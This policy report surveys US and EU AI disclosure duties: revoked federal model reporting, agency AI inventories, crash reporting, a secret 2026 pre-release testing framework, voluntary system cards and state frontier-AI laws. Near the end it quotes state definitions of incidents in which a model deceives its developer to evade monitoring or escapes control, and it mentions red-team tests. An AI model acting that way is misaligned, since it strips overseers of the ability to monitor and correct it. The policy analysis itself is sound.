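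Congress had passed no law on such models, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. In its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce argued that the government needed to know which models existed, how reliable they were and how well companies protected them from theft, because arms makers were already building AI into aircraft and signals equipment. Critics, many of them Republicans, replied that Congress had written the act to secure supplies for defence, not to supervise a new technology.

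Commerce sent companies a first compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, and in September it proposed making the reports quarterly. A company would email the department if it had trained a model above the threshold or planned to do so within six months. Commerce would then send questions about the company's training plans, its security, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour such as helping someone make a biological weapon or finding flaws in software. The company would have 30 days to answer.

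The paperwork would have been light for companies that can afford to train such large models. The Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

But the duty had few defenders outside the government. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing information collected this way unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Researchers, journalists and investors would never have seen the reports, so they had no data to lose. Only officials used the reports, and from January 2025 they worked for a president who had campaigned against the order.

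Comments on the proposal closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the election, and Commerce never finalised it. *Trump signs executive order*, by O'Brien of the Associated Press, reports that President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after returning to office. A finished regulation would have taken more work to remove, but perhaps not much more. A simple majority in Congress could have overturned a rule issued that autumn, as it did with EPA's methane rule.

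The reporting duty was also a small part of a very long order whose other subjects included civil rights, immigration and jobs. Because Trump revoked the whole order, nobody had to explain why the government no longer needed developers' test results. The government kept the legal power to ask for them, since the revocation did not change the Defense Production Act. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept the voluntary testing agreements they had signed with Commerce in 2024, so the government still saw some of what the largest developers were doing, but only on terms the developers agreed to.

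### Lists of the government's own AI

The duty on agencies began with Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020. It required most civilian agencies to list their uses of AI every year, share the lists with each other and publish them, leaving out classified and sensitive uses. Two years later Congress wrote the duty into statute through the Advancing American AI Act, part of the annual defence bill. The act requires the White House budget office to make agencies keep public inventories, but only for five years.

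The first inventories were due in 2021 under the order's timetable but came out in 2022. In December 2023, a year after the duty became law, the Government Accountability Office reported that only five of the 20 inventories it had examined were comprehensive. The other 15 had missing or inaccurate data.

The lists improved after the budget office gave agencies more detailed instructions in 2024. Agencies had to identify uses that affected people's rights or safety and say more about how they managed the risks. In December 2024 they reported more than 1,700 uses, over twice the previous year's total, although some of the increase probably came from fuller reporting.

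In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced those instructions but kept the annual inventory. It merged the rights and safety categories into one called "high-impact" AI. A government shutdown that autumn delayed the next inventory, and many agencies did not publish their 2025 lists until late January 2026.

The lists still contained information that was new to outsiders. For example, the Department of Homeland Security's inventory listed NEC as the supplier of Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app that immigration officers use on the street. Wired reported that the supplier's identity had not previously been public.

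This duty has been easy for presidents of both parties to keep. Companies don't have to file anything, so no industry campaigns against it. The budget office uses the inventories to see what agencies are buying and building. Agencies can also leave out their most sensitive uses, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not publish inventories.

### Crashes of automated vehicles

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated systems. Some of these systems only assist with steering and braking while the driver stays alert. Others, such as those in robotaxis, do all the driving within set limits. A company must report if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

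This duty looked vulnerable too. Reuters reported in December 2024 that Trump's transition team had recommended scrapping it. By Reuters' count, Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported up to mid-October that year, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, was one of Trump's closest allies. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that NHTSA instead kept the order but eased some of its requirements. The table compares the old rules with those in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

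| | Before 16 June 2025 | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| Tow-away with none of the above, driver-assistance system | Report within one day | No report |
| Tow-away with none of the above, self-driving system | Report within one day | Report within five days |
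| Minor crash, self-driving system | Monthly report of any property damage | Monthly report if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, with exceptions |

The exceptions keep some crashes with low repair costs in the data. For instance, a robotaxi scraping a wall must still be reported if no other vehicle was involved, even if the repair costs $300.

The new thresholds mainly exclude less serious crashes, but reports of those can still be useful because a software fault that dents a bumper one day could injure a cyclist another day. The change also makes trends harder to read. NHTSA changed the data fields in June 2025 and archived the older files while robotaxi fleets were growing quickly, so comparing the number of reports before and after that date can't by itself show how many crashes the narrower order missed or whether the vehicles became safer.

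The legal basis for NHTSA's order was not much stronger than that for Biden's AI order. Under the vehicle safety law, NHTSA "may" require reports by order. The agency could issue the order without notice-and-comment rulemaking, and could have withdrawn it just as quickly.

NHTSA did have a constant use for the reports, because its job includes finding defects and making sure companies recall unsafe vehicles. In October 2024 it opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after four crash reports filed under the order. That autumn Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, agreed to pay $1.5 million for leaving important details out of its reports on a crash that badly injured a pedestrian. NHTSA continued this work under Trump, and in August 2025 it began examining why Tesla had filed some reports months late.

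The public also gets most of the data. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was operating within its intended conditions, and the written account of the crash. The written account is often the most informative part, and Tesla has routinely asked NHTSA to withhold it.

The duty is still temporary. The current order expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it. When an earlier version was due to expire in April 2026, NHTSA announced that it would propose a permanent regulation, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. But NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* shows that in May 2026 the agency was still asking for "reinstatement" of the budget office's approval for the existing reports, which implies that an earlier approval had lapsed.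 Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government generally cannot penalise anyone for ignoring a request for information that lacks a valid approval number. A missed renewal could therefore give a company a defence even while the order remained in force.

### Early access for the government alone

The administration became more interested in frontier models in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing unit, announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in updated form, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House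 pivots toward safety* (2026).

On 2 June Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to the commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*. The order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

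Ten days later the government used a compulsory power, issuing an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*). Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July (Conner, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI…*, 2026). On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

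Neither step depended on the voluntary framework, which still imposes no legal duty. But a developer that had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market had a strong reason to volunteer. Conner therefore calls the result a de facto licensing system, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same argument.

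CAISI and its predecessor had published some of their test results, including a joint report with the British government on an Anthropic model in November 2024. But in June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while they implemented the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

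The White House finished the framework by its August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August officials told a group of companies that they would not publish it. People briefed on the meetings said the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported a concern that companies that had not been at the meetings might decline to take part because they knew too little about the terms.

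Keeping the tests secret is easy to defend. If the government published them, a developer could train a model to pass them, and a hostile state could learn which abilities worried American officials most. In The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

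Biden's reporting duty would not have made the companies' answers public either, but anyone could read the proposed rule, including its threshold, deadlines and list of questions, and object before it took effect. The 2026 framework had no public draft. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Outsiders who can't see the terms will also struggle to tell if a later administration changes them or stops applying them.

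### The lawsuit for the framework

On 7 August, the nonprofit watchdog Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the framework. It also asked who was taking part and what legal authority the government relied on. It sued on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government produced 132 pages in mid-September, but Marcus wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

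The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, replied for all four agencies that it was withholding every record it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them from the government's own index:

- The framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July.
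- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, which the government offered as its record on legal authority.
- Another 28 records, mostly emails telling AI developers which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release.

The public now knows the framework's length, seven pages, but not its contents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which came despite the September agreement.

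Unlike in the case about CIA spending, standing is not an obstacle here. Protect Democracy also has a good argument against one of the government's reasons for withholding the framework, that it reflects internal deliberation. Courts have long held that an agency can't use the exemption for internal deliberation to hide a policy it has already adopted.

The national security claim will be harder to defeat because judges usually defer to officials on classified material. But the claim covers only properly classified information, and The Next Web reported in August that the framework was not classified, while the tests and thresholds were. Officials may have classified the framework later, or may be relying on particular passages in it. The government also cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which Congress has twice let lapse. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

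### Why some of the duties lasted

The four cases differ in several ways at once.

| | Who began it | Legal basis | Who sees the information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest models | Biden, 2023 | Executive order | Government | Revoked in 2025 |
| Agencies' AI uses | Trump, 2020 | Executive order, then statute | Public | Kept, with new categories |
| Automated-vehicle crashes | NHTSA under Biden, 2021 | Agency order | Government and, mostly, the public | Kept but narrowed |
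| Early access to models | Trump, 2026 | Executive order, voluntary | Government and chosen partners | In use, with secret terms |

Writing the inventories into a statute probably helped them survive. To end them, an official would have needed Congress to act or would have had to ignore the law openly. But no administration has tried to end them since the statute passed, so the statute's strength is untested. A statute also can't explain why the crash-reporting order survived and the duty to report on large models did not, because each rested on a general power that officials were free to stop using.

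Support from both parties may better explain why the inventories survived. Trump had created them, and Biden expanded them. But the federal police misconduct database also had support from both parties, and Trump still ended it, like the AI reporting duty, by revoking the whole order that contained it. A duty that both parties support may therefore be safer in its own law or order than in a long list of one president's priorities.

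The crash order seems most likely to have survived because NHTSA routinely used the reports. By 2025 the agency had nearly four years of them and was using them to open investigations, while Commerce had sent its first survey less than a year before the revocation. The administration may also have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of repealing the order after a fatal accident, since crashes on public roads attract news coverage and lawsuits. Or NHTSA may have kept the order because easing it satisfied enough of the companies.

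The duty that ended was the newest of the three mandates, had the least public data and came from an order Trump had promised to repeal. Any of these facts might have ended it on its own, and one administration and so few cases are not enough to separate them. The 2026 framework adds little evidence about whether mandates survive because it has not yet faced a change of president.

The surviving duties are set to expire in early 2028, before the next president takes office. The statutory requirement for AI inventories ends around February, and the crash order ends in April. Officials who wanted to end either one would only have to let it expire.

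## How well do AI companies keep voluntary disclosure promises?

The federal duty to report on the largest models lasted less than 15 months, and the public never saw the reports. Most of what outsiders know about those models comes from documents that developers chose to publish. A system card, also called a model card, describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. A safety framework sets out how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The leading developers have promised governments that they will publish both. Most publish safety results, but in 2025 several released important models before the system card was ready, or without one. OpenAI and Anthropic have also loosened parts of their frameworks.

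### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. One was to publish reports on their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

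The commitments were loosely worded. For the first seven companies, they covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, while for those that signed in September, they covered models more powerful than the company's own best. The text set no deadline for publishing a report. An Associated Press story noted at the time that it also didn't establish who would hold the companies to account (PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023)). President Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order left the commitments in place, but they had never carried a penalty.

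In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from the United States, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to publish safety frameworks. The deadline was the next summit, in France in February 2025, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Each framework would explain at what level a risk became intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that level. Companies could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge but told Tech Monitor that regulation would have to accompany it.

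Four more companies joined later. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, although xAI's was only a draft. xAI promised a final version by 10 May, missed that date and published it in August. xAI and the companies that had published nothing faced no penalty beyond criticism.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

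Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights from theft. They may simply have kept their security practices private, which they were entitled to do. Gaps in public reporting are harder to excuse because the companies had promised to publish. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but even OpenAI earned no credit for reporting its model's limitations or suitable uses. The study can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since companies might have published the same documents without them.

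### Models released without a system card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it its most intelligent model. Within days anyone could use it for free. Google published a model card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release. The card was six pages long and contained little about tests for dangerous capabilities. Google said that the March version was experimental, that it had already done safety testing, and that it had always intended to publish a card when the model became generally available. It published fuller safety test results later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which the company denied.

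OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model" and so would not get one. When OpenAI added it to ChatGPT a month later, the company argued that GPT-4.1 was no more capable than its o3 model and introduced no new ways of using AI. It also published a web page with safety test results for several models, including GPT-4.1.

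OpenAI's explanation is stronger than Google's, because GPT-4.1 was not its most capable model and the White House commitments probably didn't require a report on it. But a less capable model can still behave worse than its predecessors, and outside researchers soon reported signs that GPT-4.1 was easier to push into harmful behaviour than GPT-4o. Google could not argue that its best model was out of scope, so it defended the timing of its report, and the commitments set no deadline. In both cases, users had the model before they had the information. A duty to publish a report by the date of any public release would have ruled out both explanations.

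Other companies were late too. OpenAI launched its deep research tool on 2 February 2025 and published the system card on 25 February. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card on 20 August, after researchers at rival companies had publicly criticised the omission.

### How developers rewrote their safety frameworks

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. On 15 April 2025, the day after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI published a new version of its framework. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, saying that other policies would cover it. It also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar protection, subject to conditions that included announcing the change publicly.

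Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its 2023 promise to unilaterally stop training more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards ready. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. In exchange, it promised more disclosure, including a public risk report every three to six months and outside review of some reports. Readers therefore got more information about the risks of Anthropic's models but a weaker assurance about what the company would do in response.

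Revisions have also added commitments. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google extended its framework to cover harmful manipulation, a risk also named in the EU's code of practice for AI developers. This risk is close to the one OpenAI had dropped months earlier.

### Three years of transparency scores

Wan and colleagues' index is the longest-running measure of what AI developers disclose. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) explains that its founders wanted to show whether the industry was becoming more or less open. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 cover the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 cover how people use it after release.

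Two researchers score every indicator separately and then settle any disagreements. In 2025 they disagreed on about 11 per cent of decisions. Each company can then contest its score or publish more information, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average that year.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who prepared the reports | Researchers | Companies | Seven companies, and researchers for the other six |
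| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 100, of which 55 were new |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the change. Nine companies appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average published score fell from about 55 to 49. Most of the remaining drop came from a change in which companies were scored. Five companies that had averaged about 63 dropped out, and four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22.

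Even the smaller fall is hard to interpret because the researchers made the test stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for broadly describing its model's abilities, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Only nine indicators were unchanged. The rise from 2023 to 2024 is also hard to interpret, because companies that wrote their own reports in 2024 could add information that researchers could not have found.

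Individual facts that companies stopped publishing are better evidence of a decline. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

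Not every company became more secretive. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Meta and OpenAI went from being the most open of the six companies scored in all three editions to being the least open by 2025. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

### Whether the tested model is the one people use

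A system card may no longer describe the model users get months after it is published. A developer can retrain a model, change its hidden instructions or adjust its safety filters while keeping the same product name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, call such a change silent if it materially alters the model's behaviour and the company doesn't disclose it. In an August 2026 paper, they examined nine developers that sell access to their own models and seven companies that host other developers' models.

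One study scored nine AI developers on 29 questions about matters such as version numbers, change logs and safety evaluations, using public documents and ordinary customer access. The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8.

| What the developer does | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Keeps a public change log | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
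| Flags changes that affect safety | 2 |
| Identifies the exact version it tested | 1 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the tested version is the one in use | 0 |

Judging by the table, developers are now fairly good at publishing test results. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, released in 2026, was more than two hundred pages long and compared the model with earlier versions. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro listed changes in safety results since the previous model, and xAI used its Grok 4.1 card to correct an error in its earlier reporting. Google and xAI published considerably less with their releases in the spring and summer of 2025.

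Test results are much less useful if nobody can connect them to a product. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but software developers connect to dated versions, such as the one from 7 August 2025, and the card doesn't identify which dated version OpenAI tested. Anthropic comes closest to solving this, since it says it tested the final released version of Opus 4.7. However, some of its figures are the highest results from several internal versions, and outsiders still can't check that the version they use is the one Anthropic tested.

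Better labelling is technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosting companies, gives every version a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that it hasn't changed. Six of the nine developers also have contract terms that restrict outside checks, either by banning benchmarking or by banning competing uses in language broad enough to discourage it.

The study measures whether outsiders could detect a silent update, not how often silent updates happen. Its most striking example, a DeepSeek product name that pointed to ten successive releases over 19 months, comes from DeepSeek's own public notes. One person scored the companies and a co-author audited the evidence, but nobody independently repeated the scoring.

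### Why companies hold back

Competition pushes companies to release models before they finish documenting them. A developer that holds a model back for three weeks to complete its system card may lose customers to a rival. If it releases the model on time and publishes the card late, it will usually face nothing worse than bad publicity.

Candid reports can also create legal trouble. If a company publishes a test in which its model helped someone plan an attack, a victim's lawyer can later use the report to show that the company knew of the danger. Capability test results, by contrast, help sell the product. Consistent with this, 12 of the 13 companies in the 2025 index published capability tests, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published risk tests when they released the model.

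Trade secrets are the reason companies give most openly for withholding information. Anthropic described the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers reconstruct its methods. These concerns are reasonable, but they can't explain all the secrecy, because IBM earned every available point on data and computing. IBM probably had less to lose, since it put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, far less than the largest models cost. It also sells to businesses, which ask more questions than consumers do because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their products.

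A careful company can gain if its rivals have to disclose too, as makers of healthier foods gained from nutrition labels. If it alone publishes its worst test results, its model may look more dangerous than theirs. Anthropic made a similar argument in September 2025, when it endorsed California's bill on frontier models. It warned that without a common requirement, developers would face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

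### The case for keeping disclosure voluntary

Voluntary promises have advantages over law. Wang and colleagues point out that companies can try different approaches and use the same one in several countries. Companies can also write for readers instead of concentrating on legal risk, and update their reports as quickly as the technology changes. A statute that listed the important tests in 2023 might have missed much of what researchers now look for.

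Voluntary reports can also include more than the law requires. IBM disclosed what it spent on its model and Anthropic wrote two hundred pages about Opus 4.7, though no law required either. Public scoring can encourage such disclosure. When companies were asked to write their own reports for the index in 2024, they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies described how they protected their model weights, which Wan and colleagues credit partly to new disclosures the index had prompted.

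Voluntary disclosure has done little about the companies that report poorly. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 out of 100 in the 2025 index and suffered no obvious consequence. Even good reports can be hard to compare, because each company chooses its own tests and which release to report on. A legal duty could make the best system cards less useful to readers if developers responded by publishing the minimum and having lawyers remove the rest, but the companies that already publish good reports are the ones that least need a law.

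*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the industry had not settled on norms for transparency. It favoured disclosure requirements, with independent ways to check companies' claims. Rishi Bommasani also helps to lead the index, so the report and the index are not fully independent evidence. A legal minimum need not stop companies from voluntarily publishing more.

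### When a broken promise breaks the law

A voluntary promise can become enforceable once a company publishes it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. States have similar laws, which their attorneys general can enforce.

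The FTC has used this power for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies, many of which federal law did not require. In 1998 it charged the web-hosting company GeoCities with misleading users about what it did with their personal information. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier FTC order, which had settled charges that it broke its privacy promises. The FTC can usually seek large fines only after a company violates such an order.

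The same reasoning could apply to a developer that told customers it would publish safety test results with every major release and then did not. This case would be harder than one about privacy, because the FTC would have to show that the missing results mattered to consumers, few of whom read system cards, and the developer could answer that the model was experimental or not at the frontier. Vague promises to act responsibly would probably not count as factual claims. And because the FTC decides which cases to bring, a new administration could ignore broken promises without repealing anything.

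Some states allow private lawsuits. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court let an activist sue Nike over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, even though he claimed no personal injury. California voters narrowed the law two years later, so a private plaintiff must now have lost money or property. Someone who paid for an AI subscription because of a specific safety promise might qualify, but a researcher who only wanted the missing report would not.

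Developers can avoid most of this risk by rewriting a promise before they break it, or by promising less. If officials strictly enforced voluntary promises but didn't require any, the companies that had promised most would face the most lawsuits.

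## What do the new AI disclosure laws require?

Since 1 January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish the safety frameworks and test summaries they previously published voluntarily. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. All four laws require developers to report serious incidents to a government body. But the three states define these incidents so narrowly that a model can break into another company's computers without its developer having to report it to the state.

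### The four laws compared

The state laws share most of their wording. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes them as an apparently coordinated set, to which Illinois added independent audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. New York's RAISE Act was originally less like California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with SB 53, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The amendments replaced the whole text, moved the start date to 1 January 2027, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

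The table compares the EU act with three state texts: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. "The code" is the EU's voluntary code of practice, one way for developers to comply with the act.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same | More than 10^25, or chosen by the Commission |
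| Who has the full duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Any company placing such a model on the EU market |
| Published | Safety framework, and risk-test summaries with each new model | Same | Same, plus audit reports | Summary of training data; under the code, safety summaries where needed |
| Government only | Incident reports and regular summaries of risk from internal use | Same | Same | Incident reports, technical documents and, under the code, full safety reports |
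| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
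| Equivalent US federal rule | Can replace incident reports | Can replace them, with copies to the state | Can replace the whole act if it also requires audits | Not applicable |

The laws differ most in their penalties. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could face an EU fine of €300 million, while California could collect at most $1 million for each violation. In all three states, smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but the main penalties apply only to large developers.

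### What developers must publish

California requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. A system card counts if it contains the required information. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, so an experimental public release counts. The law also covers any model trained with enough computation, regardless of how capable it is. The explanations that Google and OpenAI gave for late or missing system cards in 2025 would therefore no longer justify the delay or omission.

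A large developer must also follow its own published framework, and the state can penalise it for failing to. The developer may still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law doesn't set a minimum standard of safety.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers don't yet know which AI rules work, so the law lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can use to write later laws. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims. Several contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports, which gives them useful experience but also an interest in how people judge the law.

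SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on checking their disclosures. A developer must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in its tests, but it does not have to use any. It can also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though it must normally describe what it removed and why. The act does not give the emergency services office a right to inspect a model or demand the full test results. It does protect employees who work on severe risks if they report a danger or a violation to the attorney general.

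Illinois goes further by requiring each large developer, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the state's framework and reporting rules. The auditor sees unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as listed companies do, but it can't make payment depend on the result.

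New York gives officials more power. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can write rules, including additional reporting and publication requirements, and large developers must pay for its work. Illinois also charges developers for the administration of its law. These fees should make it harder for a legislature to cut the offices' funding, although officials would still have to collect them and hire staff.

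### If Washington adopts its own incident rule

All three state laws let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if state officials designate the federal rule as at least equivalent. That rule could be a guidance document, the form that agencies can most easily withdraw. If the agency withdrew it, state officials would have to cancel the designation, and the state duty would apply again. Until they did, developers that had chosen to follow the federal rule would generally still count as complying with state law.

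Another weakness of California's version is that the federal rule need not require any reports to the state, so California might not learn of incidents at companies based there. New York avoids this by requiring developers to send its office a copy of every report they file under the federal rule. Illinois doesn't require copies, but under its version the federal rule must also require independent audits. Congress has not yet created an equivalent duty.

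### What Europe requires, and what it postponed

The EU act gives officials more information than the state laws do, but gives the public less. A company that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission, test the model for systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. It must also keep technical documentation that the Commission can demand. The public gets a summary of the training data and a list of the models the Commission has classed as posing systemic risk.

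The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out the requirements in more detail. Companies that sign it give the Commission a safety framework and a full report on each model, and publish summaries of these documents if needed to assess or reduce the risks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, but the act still binds both companies.

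The EU's Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the act and postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The postponement also delays the reports of serious incidents that makers of high-risk systems must send to national authorities.

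The omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which had already applied for almost a year. The Commission gained the power to fine their developers on 2 August 2026 as planned. The EU had similarly changed its corporate sustainability directive to give the most relief to companies that had not yet filed a report. But one reason for the new delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, so it isn't clear that the EU spared the general-purpose duties because they already applied.

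### What counts as an incident

The three state laws require reports of a "critical safety incident", and they use the same four-part definition:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model and a person dies or is injured.
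- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve an AI model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

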